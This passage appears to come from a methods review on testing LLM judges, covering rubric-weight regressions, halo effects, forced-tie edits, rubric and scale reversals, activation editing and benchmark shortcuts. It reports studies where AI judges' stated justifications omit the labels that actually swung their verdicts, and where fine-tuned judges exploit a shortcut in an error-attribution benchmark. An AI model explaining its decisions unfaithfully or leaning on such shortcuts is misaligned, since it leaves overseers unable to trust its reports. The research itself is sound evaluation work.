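| QwQ-32B, reasoning off | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning on | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning off | 87.4–90.5% |

Feuer and colleagues read the high figures as a failure to follow the rubric. That may be right, but the figures could also be high because the prompt instructed judges to weigh the criteria separately for each kind of question. A judge that gave most weight to correctness in a maths problem and to style in a poem would be following that instruction, but a single set of weights would fit its verdicts badly. Noise also lowers R², and the researchers added some by recording "no preference" whenever they couldn't extract a verdict.

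The linear formula fit much better once the verdicts were converted into Elo ratings, which rank models by their wins and losses. It then explained 99.8% of the variation. A formula that reproduces a leaderboard this well may therefore be a poor guide to how the judge decided any single pair.

Bhat and Varma tested four models with three prompts on four datasets and got much better fits to individual scores (the 75.5 to 93.4% mentioned earlier). But the weights ranked the qualities in an order almost unrelated to the one human scores implied. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from −0.07 to 0.20. The structure of the rubric accounted for 38.4% of the variation in how scores combined and the choice of model for only 2.2%, so weights fitted to one judge under one rubric may mostly reflect the rubric.

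As noted earlier, a good fit also didn't mean that a judge would respond when Bhat and Varma degraded one quality of a text.

### How a general impression can imitate a formula

Suppose a judge forms one general impression of an answer and bases every score on it. Call the impression g. Each criterion score is g plus a little noise, and so is the overall score:

f_k = g + e_k and o = g + e₀.

Suppose g has a variance of 1, the noise in each criterion score has a variance of 0.25, and the noise in the overall score has a variance of 0.1. Any two criterion scores then correlate at 1/1.25 = 0.80. With five criteria, the regression gives each one a weight of about 0.19, even though no criterion score affects this judge's overall score. The regression's R² is about 0.87, well inside Bhat and Varma's range.

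The weights predict the wrong change in the overall score when someone edits a text. If an edit lowers the clarity score by one point and leaves the general impression alone, the regression predicts that the overall score will fall by 0.19, but the overall score stays the same. If muddled writing lowers the general impression by one point, all five criterion scores and the overall score fall by one point. In the second case, clarity affects this judge's overall score by about five times its fitted weight.

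This is a halo effect, and *LLM Judges as Raters* measured it in 12 judges of student essays. After a correction for real differences between essays, the correlation between criterion scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across the judges. Among six cheaper judges, scoring each criterion in a separate request lowered the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. The essays were the same, so this drop is good evidence that some of the correlation comes from the judging.

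People do this too. When judges and trained human raters scored the same traits of the same English essays, the judges' median was 0.19 on one set, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the humans, and 0.37 on another, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. The study leaves the comparison unresolved because the human figures were far lower in an analysis of the human raters alone.

Separate requests are therefore the better source of scores for a regression, but weights fitted to those scores may not describe a judge that applies all the criteria at once. Feuer and colleagues found that scoring criteria one at a time changed the raw scores dramatically but preserved the ranking of models.

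A more direct check is to edit one quality and watch every score. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) did this for generated text such as summaries and paraphrases in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* They had noticed that GPT-3.5's scores for one quality sometimes matched people's scores for a different quality better than people's scores for the same one, and that its comments on fluency included other matters. So they designed 18 kinds of edit, each aimed at one quality. For example, they swapped sentences to target coherence, added spelling mistakes to target grammar, and invented a detail about a tablet's battery life to target hallucination. Each edit should lower the scores for the targeted quality and any broader quality that includes it, but not the others. They found that judges confused the criteria, including GPT-4, the strongest model they tested.

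The same check works on a forced tie. Say a tester corrects the physics in answer B and the judge's clarity score for B rises from 2 to 4. If blind human raters also find the new version clearer, the edit changed clarity as well as accuracy, and the tester should reject it. If they see no difference in clarity, the judge's clarity score probably reflects its general impression of the answer.

### When the scores and the probe disagree

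A regression may give clarity a large weight even though forcing a tie on clarity flips almost no verdicts. A halo effect would produce this, and so would a log in which clear answers were usually correct. The weight may also be right, but the winners' leads too large for the tie to reverse. Overall scores can distinguish these cases. If the tie shrinks the winner's lead by about the amount the regression predicts, clarity has the weight it seemed to have.

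The opposite disagreement is likely for criteria on which answers seldom differ. If every answer in a log is safe, safety explains none of the variation in verdicts and the regression can't estimate its weight, but the first unsafe answer may still lose outright. In that case the tester should trust the probe's result if the edits passed their checks.

Before running the judge, it is better to use the fitted weights and the margin inequality to predict which pairs will flip. Comparing only total flip rates with total weights discards much of the information. Suppose the weights predict flips in 50 of 100 pairs. If 40 of those 50 flip and only 5 of the other 50 do, the weights describe how the judge responds to edits. If 22 of the predicted pairs flip and 20 of the others do, the weights don't describe its responses, even though the overall flip rate of 42% is close to the predicted 50%.

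### Reversing the criterion and keeping the answer

A forced tie changes the answers but not the rubric, so it can't show whether the rubric's mention of clarity is the reason clarity affects the verdict. Changing the rubric can test this. If the judge follows the written criterion, reversing that criterion should reverse the verdict on the same answer.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* ran both kinds of test on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by clinicians. Qwen2.5-7B was the judge and Mistral-7B made the edits, which the researchers inspected by hand. In the test that reversed the reply and kept the criterion, the verdict changed as intended in 37.7% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. The judge passed 59% of the replies meant to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it, so it responded only weakly to the difference.

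In the other test, Mistral-7B rewrote the criterion to mean the opposite, and the reply stayed the same. The test covered 1,000 conversations, with replies from a Gemma model and a LLaMA model. The verdict reversed in 16.8% of the Gemma cases and 32.2% of the LLaMA cases.

These rates assume that each reply met exactly one version of the criterion, so they may make the judge look worse than it is. A natural way to reverse the criterion "advises the patient to see a doctor today" is "advises the patient not to see a doctor today". A reply that discusses only diet does neither, so a perfect judge would fail it both times. A correct verdict is guaranteed to change only if the reversed version is a strict negation, such as "does not advise the patient to see a doctor today".

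The published counts suggest that this problem was common:

| Outcome for the same reply | Gemma replies | LLaMA replies |
|---|---|---|
| Passed one version and failed the other | 168 | 322 |
| Failed both versions | 824 | 646 |
| Passed both versions | 8 | 31 |
| Expected to pass both if the two verdicts were unrelated | 7 | 29 |

If the two versions are strict negations, their pass rates should add up to 100%, however good or bad the replies are. They added up to 18.4% for Gemma and 38.4% for LLaMA. A judge that failed nearly everything would also produce such low totals, but this judge passed about half of the replies in the test that varied the reply. If every reply that failed both versions really met neither, the judge was right to fail them, and it reversed its verdict in 95% of the remaining Gemma cases and 91% of the remaining LLaMA cases.

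That is the most generous reading, and the last two rows of the table are evidence against it. A reply can't both give a piece of advice and give its opposite, so passing one version should make it much less likely to pass the other. Instead, replies passed both versions about as often as they would have if the two verdicts were independent. Some of these cases may be failed reversals that didn't change the criterion's meaning, and some may be noise, since the judge ran at temperature 1 and gave one verdict per version. Imperfect reversals could therefore explain a large part of the failure, but these counts show no sign that the judge treated the two versions as opposites.

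A tester can settle this by having people mark each reply against both versions and keeping only the cases where their verdict changes. Writing strict negations also helps, even when they sound less natural.

### Reversing only the numbers

Some changes to a rubric should leave the judgment exactly as it was. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, kept every description in a rubric and reversed the numbers attached to them, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent". On a five-point scale, they converted each reversed score s back to 6 − s and checked whether it matched the original. They also ran the original rubric twice, to see how often the judge matched itself. The difference between the two agreement rates measures the effect of the reversal beyond ordinary inconsistency:

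Δ = agreement between identical runs − agreement after reversal.

They tested seven judges on five benchmarks. The difference exceeded their threshold of 0.02 in 30 of the 35 judge-benchmark pairs, and in 25 of those the confidence interval was entirely above zero.

The repeat run changed the ranking of judges. On SummEval, a benchmark of summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score after reversal 80.8% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 81.9% of the time, so they look equally robust. But Gemma gave the same score in 97.7% of repeats and GPT-5.4 in only 86.2%. Reversal therefore lowered agreement by about 17 points for Gemma and about 4 for GPT-5.4, and most of GPT-5.4's changed scores would have changed without it.

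Criterion scores are an unreliable basis for the regressions above if they depend on which end of the scale is "good". Kim and colleagues suggest scoring in both directions and averaging, which did not reduce agreement with human judgments in their tests. Reversing the scale is also a useful control for a tester who plans to change the rubric, because it doesn't change what the judge is supposed to value, so any effect must have another cause.

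### When a rubric change and the probe disagree

Suppose a tester ties many pairs on clarity and, separately, deletes clarity from the rubric and judges the original pairs again. There are four possible results:

| Tie on clarity | Clarity deleted from rubric | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts change | Verdicts change | The judge uses clarity, at least partly because the rubric lists it |
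| Verdicts change | Verdicts stay | The judge favours clear answers without being told to |
| Verdicts stay | Verdicts change | The deletion changed how the judge weighs other criteria, or any rewording has this effect |
| Verdicts stay | Verdicts stay | Clarity did not decide these pairs |

The result in the second row could be common, so it needs careful interpretation. If the rubric still asks for helpful answers, the judge may count clarity as part of helpfulness, so deleting the clarity criterion is not the same as telling the judge to ignore clarity. The tester can add that instruction and run the pairs again. For the third row, the obvious control is a rubric that rewords the clarity criterion without changing its meaning. If rewording the criterion changes as many verdicts as deleting it, the tester can't attribute the effect of the deletion to clarity specifically.

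The difference between the first two rows matters to developers. If the judge rewards clarity only because the rubric lists it, they can change what it rewards by editing the rubric, but they may need a different judge if it rewards clarity whether or not the rubric lists it.

### Labels that change verdicts and go unmentioned

Reading the judge's explanation is the easiest check, but in Freedman and Toni's experiments the attribute a model named matched the inferred driver in only 61.0% of cases. Experiments with labels are a stricter test because the experimenter knows exactly what changed.

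In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair, the researchers added a sentence labelling each text, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)", and then swapped these labels between the two texts. The judge had to pick a winner and briefly explain why it was better.

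On the factual questions, GPT-4o picked the first answer 72% of the time when that answer was labelled as from 2025 and the other as from 1950, and 42% of the time when the dates were swapped. At least 30 of the 100 verdicts therefore depended on the dates. Gemini's figures were 58% and 42%. GPT-4o also favoured an answer labelled as an expert's over one labelled as from an unknown source, with a shift of 18 points. None of either model's justifications mentioned a label. They cited qualities of the chosen answer, such as clarity and completeness.

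*The Judge Who Never Admits* extended the experiment to six judges and added labels for the writer's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Some of these judges did mention the labels, though not reliably where they mattered:

| Judge | Label | Task | Net shift in verdicts (points) | Justifications mentioning the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Date | Factual answers | 30 | 0% |
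| Gemma 3 27B | Date | Factual answers | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3 235B | Date | Factual answers | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3 235B | Education | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Ethnicity | Factual answers | 0 | 25% |
| Qwen3 235B | Ethnicity | Factual answers | −3 | 46% |

Claude 3 Haiku's preference between stories depended overwhelmingly on their supposed date, but its justifications never mentioned the date. Qwen3 mentioned ethnicity in nearly half of its justifications on the factual questions, where ethnicity had a tiny net effect on its verdicts. Whether a justification mentions a factor is therefore a poor guide to whether that factor changed the verdict, although a net effect near zero could still include flips in both directions that cancel out.

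The prompt asked for a brief explanation of why the winner was better, and leaving out a reason is not the same as denying it. The date may also be relevant to a factual question, since an answer from 1950 could be outdated, though it hardly matters for a short story. The rate of mentions covers all pairs, including those where the label made no difference and an accurate explanation would have left it out. Separate rates for pairs that flipped and pairs that didn't would be more informative. Separating them wouldn't change the rates of zero, since GPT-4o never mentioned the date in the cases where it decided the verdict. All of these judges are older models, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

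When a forced tie shows that clarity decided a verdict but the justification doesn't mention clarity, the omission is very weak evidence against the probe.

### Five ways of showing the same two texts

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, looked at how explanations change along with labels. In most of their experiments, a judge compared two paraphrased summaries that one language model had written of the same document, so there was little real difference to find. The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They saw each pair under five conditions:

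- Blind: no labels.
- Truth: correct labels for the source of each summary, such as a language model or an older extraction method.
- Flip: the labels swapped.
- Placebo: a credible-looking badge that gives no information.
- Reveal-After: swapped labels first, then the correct ones, with a chance to revise.

For pairs of paraphrases from one model, the source labels were of course arbitrary, and "correct" means only the assignment the researchers started from.

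They compared three procedures. In the first, the judge was simply asked for a verdict. In the second, it reasoned through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the third, which they call Proof-Before-Preference, it wrote notes on each criterion with supporting quotations, which it could not edit later, and then scored and ranked the summaries from the notes alone.

After the labels were revealed, judges changed 76 to 85% of their verdicts under the plain request, 76 to 82% when they reasoned through the criteria, and 5 to 22% when their notes were locked. Tapwal and colleagues conclude that locking the evidence makes labels less likely to change judges' verdicts.

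Locked notes may well have this effect, but two features of the design could inflate the difference. None of the five conditions asks the judge again with the labels unchanged, so some of the revisions may come from being asked twice. The locked-notes procedure also produced far more ties (82 to 94% of equivalent pairs in the Blind condition, against almost none under the plain request), and a judge that has called a tie has no preference to reverse. The extra ties are themselves an improvement, because a tie is the right verdict for equivalent summaries.

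The explanations changed even when the verdict didn't. The average distance between an explanation with labels and one without was 0.75 to 0.81, where 0 means identical. This figure is hard to take literally. By the paper's formula, a distance of 0.75 implies a similarity of −0.5, which would be strange for two defences of the same choice between the same texts. The same measure gave only 0.08 to 0.28 in the paper's later tests, and the paper reports no confidence intervals. Recording which criteria each explanation names would be a better way to check whether a judge's reasons have changed, since new wording can express the same reason.

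When the researchers padded a summary with redundant text or made it sound more confident, judges that reasoned through the criteria shifted towards it by 8 to 14 points, compared with 4 to 11 points for judges that gave a plain verdict and at most 2 points for locked notes. Between 48 and 70% of the criteria-based explanations also echoed the added cue, for instance by treating extra words as detail. An explanation organised by criterion may look more trustworthy than a loose one but still justify a choice that the judge made because of padding.

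### Testing an explanation by running it

An explanation is much more useful when it predicts something. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) treat an explanation of a model's behaviour as a claim about what would happen if someone edited the prompt. They study language models in general, but their method applies to judges almost unchanged.

In their leading example, Gemma 3 27B described a short piece of code with a function called randomNum, whose inputs were named "max" and "min". The description gave the output of randomNum(10, 2) as numbers from 2 to 9, when the code returns 2 to 11. This kind of mistake appeared in 26 of 30 responses. One possible explanation was that the input names caused it. The researchers' system renamed the inputs "a" and "b", left the rest of the code alone, and sampled 30 new responses, only one of which contained the mistake.

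The system, called CHIVE, automates this. An AI agent looks for unexpected behaviour, proposes causes, and tests them with 5 to 15 edits. To build a set of test questions, the researchers counted an edit as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the frequency moved by no more than 15. They left out the cases in between, where noise could easily determine the answer.

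Other methods of explanation only sometimes helped to predict the results. A strong model read a conversation and estimated whether a given edit would change the behaviour. None of three tools that interpret a model's internal activity improved its predictions. Training models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour did improve predictions. When models were trained to write open-ended explanations, the explanations helped weaker models predict the target model's behaviour but misled stronger ones with specific claims that were often wrong.

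The researchers also looked for privileged access, meaning information about its own workings that a model has and an outside observer lacks. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from the same data. The second model's predictions were just as accurate. If that holds for judges, a judge's explanation of its verdict deserves no more trust than a good guess by another model given the same evidence.

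Testing an AI judge's explanation often requires a forced tie. Suppose the judge compares answer A with the corrected version of answer B, picks A, and explains that A is easier to follow. If the explanation is right, A should stop winning when B is edited to be equally clear. The tester runs the original pair 30 times, half in each order, and A wins 28 times. After the edit, A wins 4 of 30. This drop of 80 percentage points supports the explanation. If A had still won 26 times, the drop would have been only 7 points, and clarity would not have been necessary for the win.

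That second result doesn't quite prove the explanation false, because clarity and some other advantage may each have been enough to decide the verdict. The two-by-two design described earlier can check this. It also suits explanations that list several reasons, such as "A is correct and clear". The tester should decide which edits each explanation implies before seeing any results, because otherwise almost any outcome can be made to fit the explanation.

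A flip in a single pair is also weak evidence that the judge's explanation is right, since a tie on clarity might flip many verdicts whatever explanation the judge gives. A fairer test compares pairs where the judge names clarity with similar pairs where it names something else. If tying clarity flips 30 of 50 verdicts in the first group and 8 of 50 in the second, the explanations help identify the verdicts that clarity decided. If the counts are 20 and 18, the explanations add almost no information.

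## What a flip or its absence shows about reliance on a cue

Saying that an AI judge "relies on" a cue can mean at least five things, some of which need much more evidence than others. If the cue is a source citation, reliance could mean that citations predict the right verdict because correct answers in the test set usually cite a source and wrong ones usually don't. This can be true whatever the judge does with the citations. Reliance could also mean that removing a citation changes the judge's verdict, or that moving it from answer A to answer B switches the verdict from A to B. It could mean that the judge starts to make mistakes once the citations are gone, or that a particular part of the model carries the citation's effect.

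| Claim | Evidence it needs | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The cue predicts the right answer | A rule that sees only the cue does well on new cases | Assuming that the judge uses the cue |
| Changing the cue changes verdicts | More verdicts change than after a placebo edit | Assuming that the verdicts went where the cue pointed |
| Verdicts move where the cue points | The judge picks the cued option more often than it would without the cue | Assuming that a judge whose verdicts don't follow a cue doesn't need it |
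| The judge fails without the cue | Accuracy falls when the cue goes but the other evidence stays, and falls by more than in controls | Assuming that the failure reveals what happens inside the model |
| A particular internal process carries the cue | Editing that process changes the cue's effect, and similar edits elsewhere don't | Assuming that ordinary verdicts depend on that process |

The second row is easy to confuse with the third because a flip rate doesn't measure the direction of a change. For example, when *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* varied the replies, about a third of the verdicts that changed did so in the wrong direction.

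### A rule that finds 99.7% of errors

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested most of these claims on the same data. They studied judges that read the log of an AI agent's run and name the step where the agent went wrong. In one run, the agent acts as if it has found a book, although an earlier step shows that it hasn't. A good judge would notice the contradiction.

The data were 311 runs of ALFAgent, which plays text-based games, from the Who&When Pro benchmark. The benchmark's makers created each failure by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step of a 30-step run and then letting the run continue. As a side effect, the agent's written reasoning stops at the error. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning, without reading it, finds 310 of the 311 errors.

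GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, none of them trained on the benchmark, found 56 to 59% of the errors. Judges that always applied the rule would have found far more, but these three might have used it in some runs. To find out, Xu and Gao left the error unchanged and moved the boundary where the reasoning stops to step 30. They did this by adding one generic sentence, saying only that the run continues, to every empty reasoning field after the error. Of the judges' 536 correct predictions at the old boundary, one moved to step 30 and 490 stayed where they were.

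The boundary was enough to identify almost every right answer, but these judges hardly used it. They did need the reasoning, since deleting all of it lowered their accuracy by 42 to 46 points. But deleting the reasoning also deletes the boundary, so that test alone couldn't have shown which of the two the judges had used.

The researchers then trained two small Qwen models on the benchmark's labels, twice each with different random seeds. These fine-tuned judges scored 99.7 to 100% on tasks they hadn't seen, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. For a harder test, another model filled the empty fields with task-related reasoning that stated a purpose for each later action. The table shows accuracy with each kind of added text and how many correct answers at the old boundary moved to step 30 in the harder test.

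| Judge | Original | Generic sentence added | Task-related reasoning added | Moved to step 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 61.1% | 54.7% | 0 of 183 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 54.7% | 48.2% | 0 of 178 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 51.4% | 50.5% | 46.9% | 1 of 159 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained, first seed | 99.7% | 86.5% | 64.0% | 7 of 309 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained, second seed | 99.7% | 98.4% | 68.8% | 7 of 309 |
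| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained, first seed | 100.0% | 70.4% | 2.3% | 26 of 310 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained, second seed | 99.7% | 40.5% | 0.6% | 0 of 309 |

The fine-tuned judges lost 31 to 99 points of accuracy when task-related reasoning moved the boundary, yet at most 8.4% of their answers followed the boundary. The loss of accuracy shows that they depended on it, but a tester who measured only how often answers followed it would have thought them almost as independent of it as GPT-4.1.

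The count of answers that followed the boundary may be too strict, though. In the original runs, the reasoning always stopped before the final step, so step 30 was never a correct answer in training, and the judges may have learned not to give it. Of the 1.5B model's correct answers that turned wrong, 216 of 304 with one seed and 175 of 309 with the other changed to step 29. Some of these answers may have followed the boundary loosely. When testers move a cue, they should point it at an answer the judge could plausibly give, and count near misses separately.

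### What the control texts rule out

To test whether any extra text would confuse the fine-tuned judges, Xu and Gao added the generic sentence to the steps before the error, which leaves the boundary in place. The second-seed models lost no points. The 1.5B model had lost 59 points when the same sentence came after the error, so its loss was due to where the sentence appeared. The control is less informative for the 8B model, which had lost only 1.3 points when the sentence came after the error.

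Rewording the reasoning at the error step changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points for every judge tested. This rules out dependence on exact phrasing, such as memorised phrases that tend to appear in errors. The judges may still have depended on the agent's claims, which the rewording kept.

A third possibility is that the task-related reasoning itself looked like an error. A simple classifier that scores the words of each step separately, and so can't detect where the reasoning stops, found every error in the original runs and 91% after the addition. The researchers conclude from this that the added text alone explains at most 9 points of the fine-tuned judges' losses. That is a fair estimate but not a strict limit, because text that doesn't mislead a word classifier may still mislead a language model. Qwen3-8B lost only 4.5 points before training, which is probably the better comparison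 because it involves the same model reading the same text.

### Matching the comparison to the claim

A comparison is evidence only for the cause it isolates. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave language models 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each with a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Three models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often with the sentence than without it. The models already chose it about 22% of the time without the sentence, so a tester who skipped this baseline would have reported an effect of nearly 90 points.

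Comparison with the baseline shows that the sentence changed answers, but not that the expert was the reason, because any sentence that names an option might have some effect. Testing whether the expert mattered requires a comparison with the same sentence without the expert. If the expert's sentence raises the rate by 65 points and the version without the expert raises it by 50, only the extra 15 points are evidence that expertise mattered.

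Eftekharizadeh mainly studied whether a model uses the expert's sentence again when it explains its answer. The model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, showed almost perfectly which option the sentence had named. In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing that information from one place changed the model's predictions about how the explanation would begin. The change was only 0.28% as large as the effect of naming a different option in the prompt, but larger than the change from erasing a random pattern with similar statistics.

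Eftekharizadeh also built a pattern by the same procedure after scrambling the labels that recorded which option the sentence named. Erasing this meaningless pattern reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect was not specific to the expert's choice. Eftekharizadeh classifies such a failure as "not established", because the explanation might still depend on the sentence through some other part of the model.

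A single edit can also change two things at once. The answer under discussion stayed fixed, so changing the option the expert named also changed whether the expert agreed with that answer. Similarly, moving a citation from B to A gives A a source and removes one from B. Adding a citation to A alone, and separately removing B's, would show which change mattered.

### What editing activations adds

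In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) edited the activations of 41 open-weight judges. They ran each judge on the same pair of answers in both orders, copied the activations at one layer from the swapped run into the original run, and let the rest of the model finish. In the median judge, the earliest point at which this changed most verdicts was 58% of the way through the network. The final verdict could not be read directly from the activations until about 91%. They tested only ten depths and 8 to 12 pairs per judge, so the 58% is approximate.

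Unlike editing answers, this method keeps the prompt the same, so no side effect of rewriting can explain the result. It can also show which parts of the model matter. Position bias depended partly on a few attention heads, which are components that move information between parts of a text. Switching off the most important heads reduced the bias by 33 to 54%, compared with about 3% for heads chosen at random. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the bias by 51% on others. This is good evidence that these heads carry some of the position bias, though much of it must depend on other parts of the model.

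Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims: that information is present in a judge's activations, that editing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the information to reach its verdict. They establish only the first two. On a set of pairs in which the more appealing answer is the worse one, the judges' verdicts matched human labels 45.6% of the time. A small classifier trained on the same judges' activations matched the labels 84.6% of the time, and 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features. The activations often contained the information needed for the right verdict when the judge gave the wrong one, so finding information in the activations can't show that the verdict depended on it.

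Copying activations from a swapped run brings over every difference between the two runs, so it shows where a verdict forms but not which criterion decided it. A tester could instead copy activations from a run in which the answers tie on clarity, and use a placebo version as the control.

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) found internal patterns linked to seven kinds of bias. Adding a pattern produced biased scores on ordinary inputs, and subtracting it restored normal scores on biased ones. Random patterns of the same size had roughly a tenth of the effect. They claim only that these patterns are enough to change scores, and leave open whether bias normally works through them.

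### No flip, so no reliance

If changing a cue doesn't change a judge's verdicts, that is often good evidence that the judge doesn't rely on it, provided that the test could have detected an effect. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, labels giving the writer's gender had a negligible effect on verdicts, but the same kind of edit with other labels did affect these judges. Averaged over all labels, the net shift was about 23% for stories and 18% for factual answers. So the method could detect an effect, and gender labels probably don't matter much for these tasks.

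The absence of flips is much harder to interpret without a known effect for comparison. The winner's margin may have been too large for one tie to reverse, or a second cue may have been enough to preserve the verdict. The edit may also have been too weak. One of the trained Qwen3-8B judges lost only 1.3 points with the generic sentence and seemed to ignore the boundary, but it lost 30.9 points with task-related reasoning.

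A coarse output can also hide an effect. When Eftekharizadeh edited the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, the model's next-word predictions changed measurably, but 1,987 of 2,010 measurements of the written explanations showed exactly zero change.

A tester can therefore fairly conclude that the judge does not rely on a cue if the edit passed its manipulation check, a similar edit produced an effect that the tester knew to expect, no other cue could have made up for the missing one, and the confidence interval excludes any effect large enough to matter. Even then, the conclusion applies only to changes of the size the tester made.

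### A flip, so bias

If an edit changes nothing relevant to the rubric but flips verdicts more often than a placebo does, it seems fair to call the difference bias, because an unbiased judge would have no reason to change its verdict. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) interprets its results this way for 12 kinds of cue, including length and position, and reports severe biases in most of the judges it tested.

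Whether a flip counts against a judge depends on whether the cue is irrelevant. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) runs nine standard bias tests, one of which makes the better answer worse. A judge that changes its verdict in that test is right to do so, and the paper counts the change as a detection. Chen and colleagues define a valid judge as one that ignores changes that don't matter and responds to those that do. Their tests concern scientific claims that go beyond the evidence, where removing a hedge can matter a great deal.

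Self-preference, in which a judge favours its own answers, is a harder case because a judge's own answer is sometimes better. Researchers have therefore looked at cases where the judge's answer was wrong. But Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a judge that got a question wrong may also struggle to tell which answer is better, and could pick a wrong answer whoever wrote it. So they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question.

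On a reading-comprehension test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33.5%, but this doesn't show self-preference, because it gave other models' wrong answers 7.6 points more. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated earlier experiments, about half the results lost statistical significance. Some bias remained. On a helpfulness test, Gemma 2 9B favoured its own inferior answers over other models' inferior answers by 22.9 points.

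An expert's opinion can also be good evidence, particularly when the judge has no way to check an answer, but it is much weaker evidence once the judge has checked. In one case from Brown and colleagues, a judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database, as the task required. It then clearly erred by failing the run because a note said that an expert had found a fault. The judge gave the run 0.70 with the note and 0.99 without it.

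Treating every flip as bias can make a model worse. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared four methods of training two small models to give the same answer with or without a suggestion such as "I believe the answer is B". In the pooled results, correct suggestions lost at least as much influence as wrong ones, so the models had learned to discount suggestions without learning when to trust them. These models answered questions rather than judging answers, but training a judge to ignore citations could cause the same problem.

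A flip is evidence of bias when the cue carries no information about the criteria, or when the judge has better evidence and ignores it. Testers can check whether the judge ignores better evidence by including pairs in which the cue is right and pairs in which it is wrong. A judge that uses a cue sensibly should follow it less often when it can verify the answer itself. In some cases, whether to accept reliance on a cue is a matter of choice, and *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) advises anyone choosing a judge to decide which biases are acceptable for their purpose.

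### The highest flip rate, so the greatest weight

Within one set of pairs, the criterion with the highest flip rate is the one on which the winners most often needed their lead to win. A developer who cares only about those pairs may not need to know more. The highest flip rate also indicates that the judge gives that criterion the most weight, if the judge adds up its scores on the criteria, the tester used the same pairs when forcing a tie on each criterion, and the answers differed by similar amounts on each one.

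The last condition often fails. Suppose a judge gives correctness a weight of 6 per point and clarity a weight of 3. If the winner usually leads by half a point on correctness and two points on clarity, correctness contributes 3 to its lead and clarity contributes 6. Tying clarity will then flip more verdicts than tying correctness, even though clarity has half the weight.

Edits inside a model raise the same issue. A fourth model in Eftekharizadeh's study, Llama-3.2-1B, passed one of the tests that the other three had failed. But the real edit had changed the model's activations about three times as much as the scrambled control and about twelve times as much as the random one, so its larger effect might have come from the size of the edit.

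The relative influence of cues can also differ between judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that swapping two answers changed 32% of verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B, while its measure of bias towards padded answers was 55%. For the stronger MiniMax models, both figures were about 13%.

### From edited pairs to ordinary use

The best reason to trust a result from edited pairs is that they can isolate one quality, which ordinary pairs can't do because their qualities usually change together. If the effect also appears with different topics, wordings and sizes of lead, it will probably appear in ordinary use, but its size there will depend on which cases are common.

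Xu and Gao's results on AFTraj show how much a single average can depend on the mix of cases. The benchmark combines errors that researchers inserted with errors that agents made on their own. A classifier that reads one step at a time found 65.7% of the inserted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. Because the test set has 108 inserted errors and 55 natural ones, the two methods tie at 50.3% overall. With a larger share of natural errors, GPT-4.1 would have scored higher than the classifier. Subject matter may explain part of the gap between inserted and natural errors, since all the coding errors were inserted.

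Vision-language judges are just as sensitive to how often a cue misleads. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), their accuracy was above 65% when the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of pairs, but fell to just above chance when the researchers raised that share to 50%.

Where a cue is placed can also matter. Gupta and colleagues always put the suggested answer at the start of the prompt during training. When they moved it to the end, two of their four methods removed less than a tenth of the harm from wrong suggestions. Both methods would have looked successful if tested only with the suggestion at the start.

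Testers can correct for the mix of cases by measuring the flip rate separately for each kind of pair and weighting each rate by how common that kind is in practice. Suppose forcing a tie on the cue flips the verdict in 40% of close pairs and 5% of lopsided ones. A test set with equal numbers of each gives a flip rate of 22.5%. If only a tenth of ordinary pairs are close, the expected rate is 8.5%. This correction works only if the edited answers resemble ordinary ones and the judge, prompt and layout stay the same.

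A result should therefore come with enough detail for readers to see where it applies. In an invented test, tying clarity changes 62 of 200 verdicts and a placebo changes 16, with 50 pairs changing only after the real edit and 4 only after the placebo. The tester could write:

> The test used 200 pairs of short science answers, one pair per question, in which Judge J (version 2.1, standard prompt, temperature 0) had chosen the clearer answer in both orders. Rewriting the other answer to be equally clear changed the verdict in 31% of pairs. A placebo rewrite of similar size changed it in 8%, a difference of 23 percentage points (95% interval 17 to 29).
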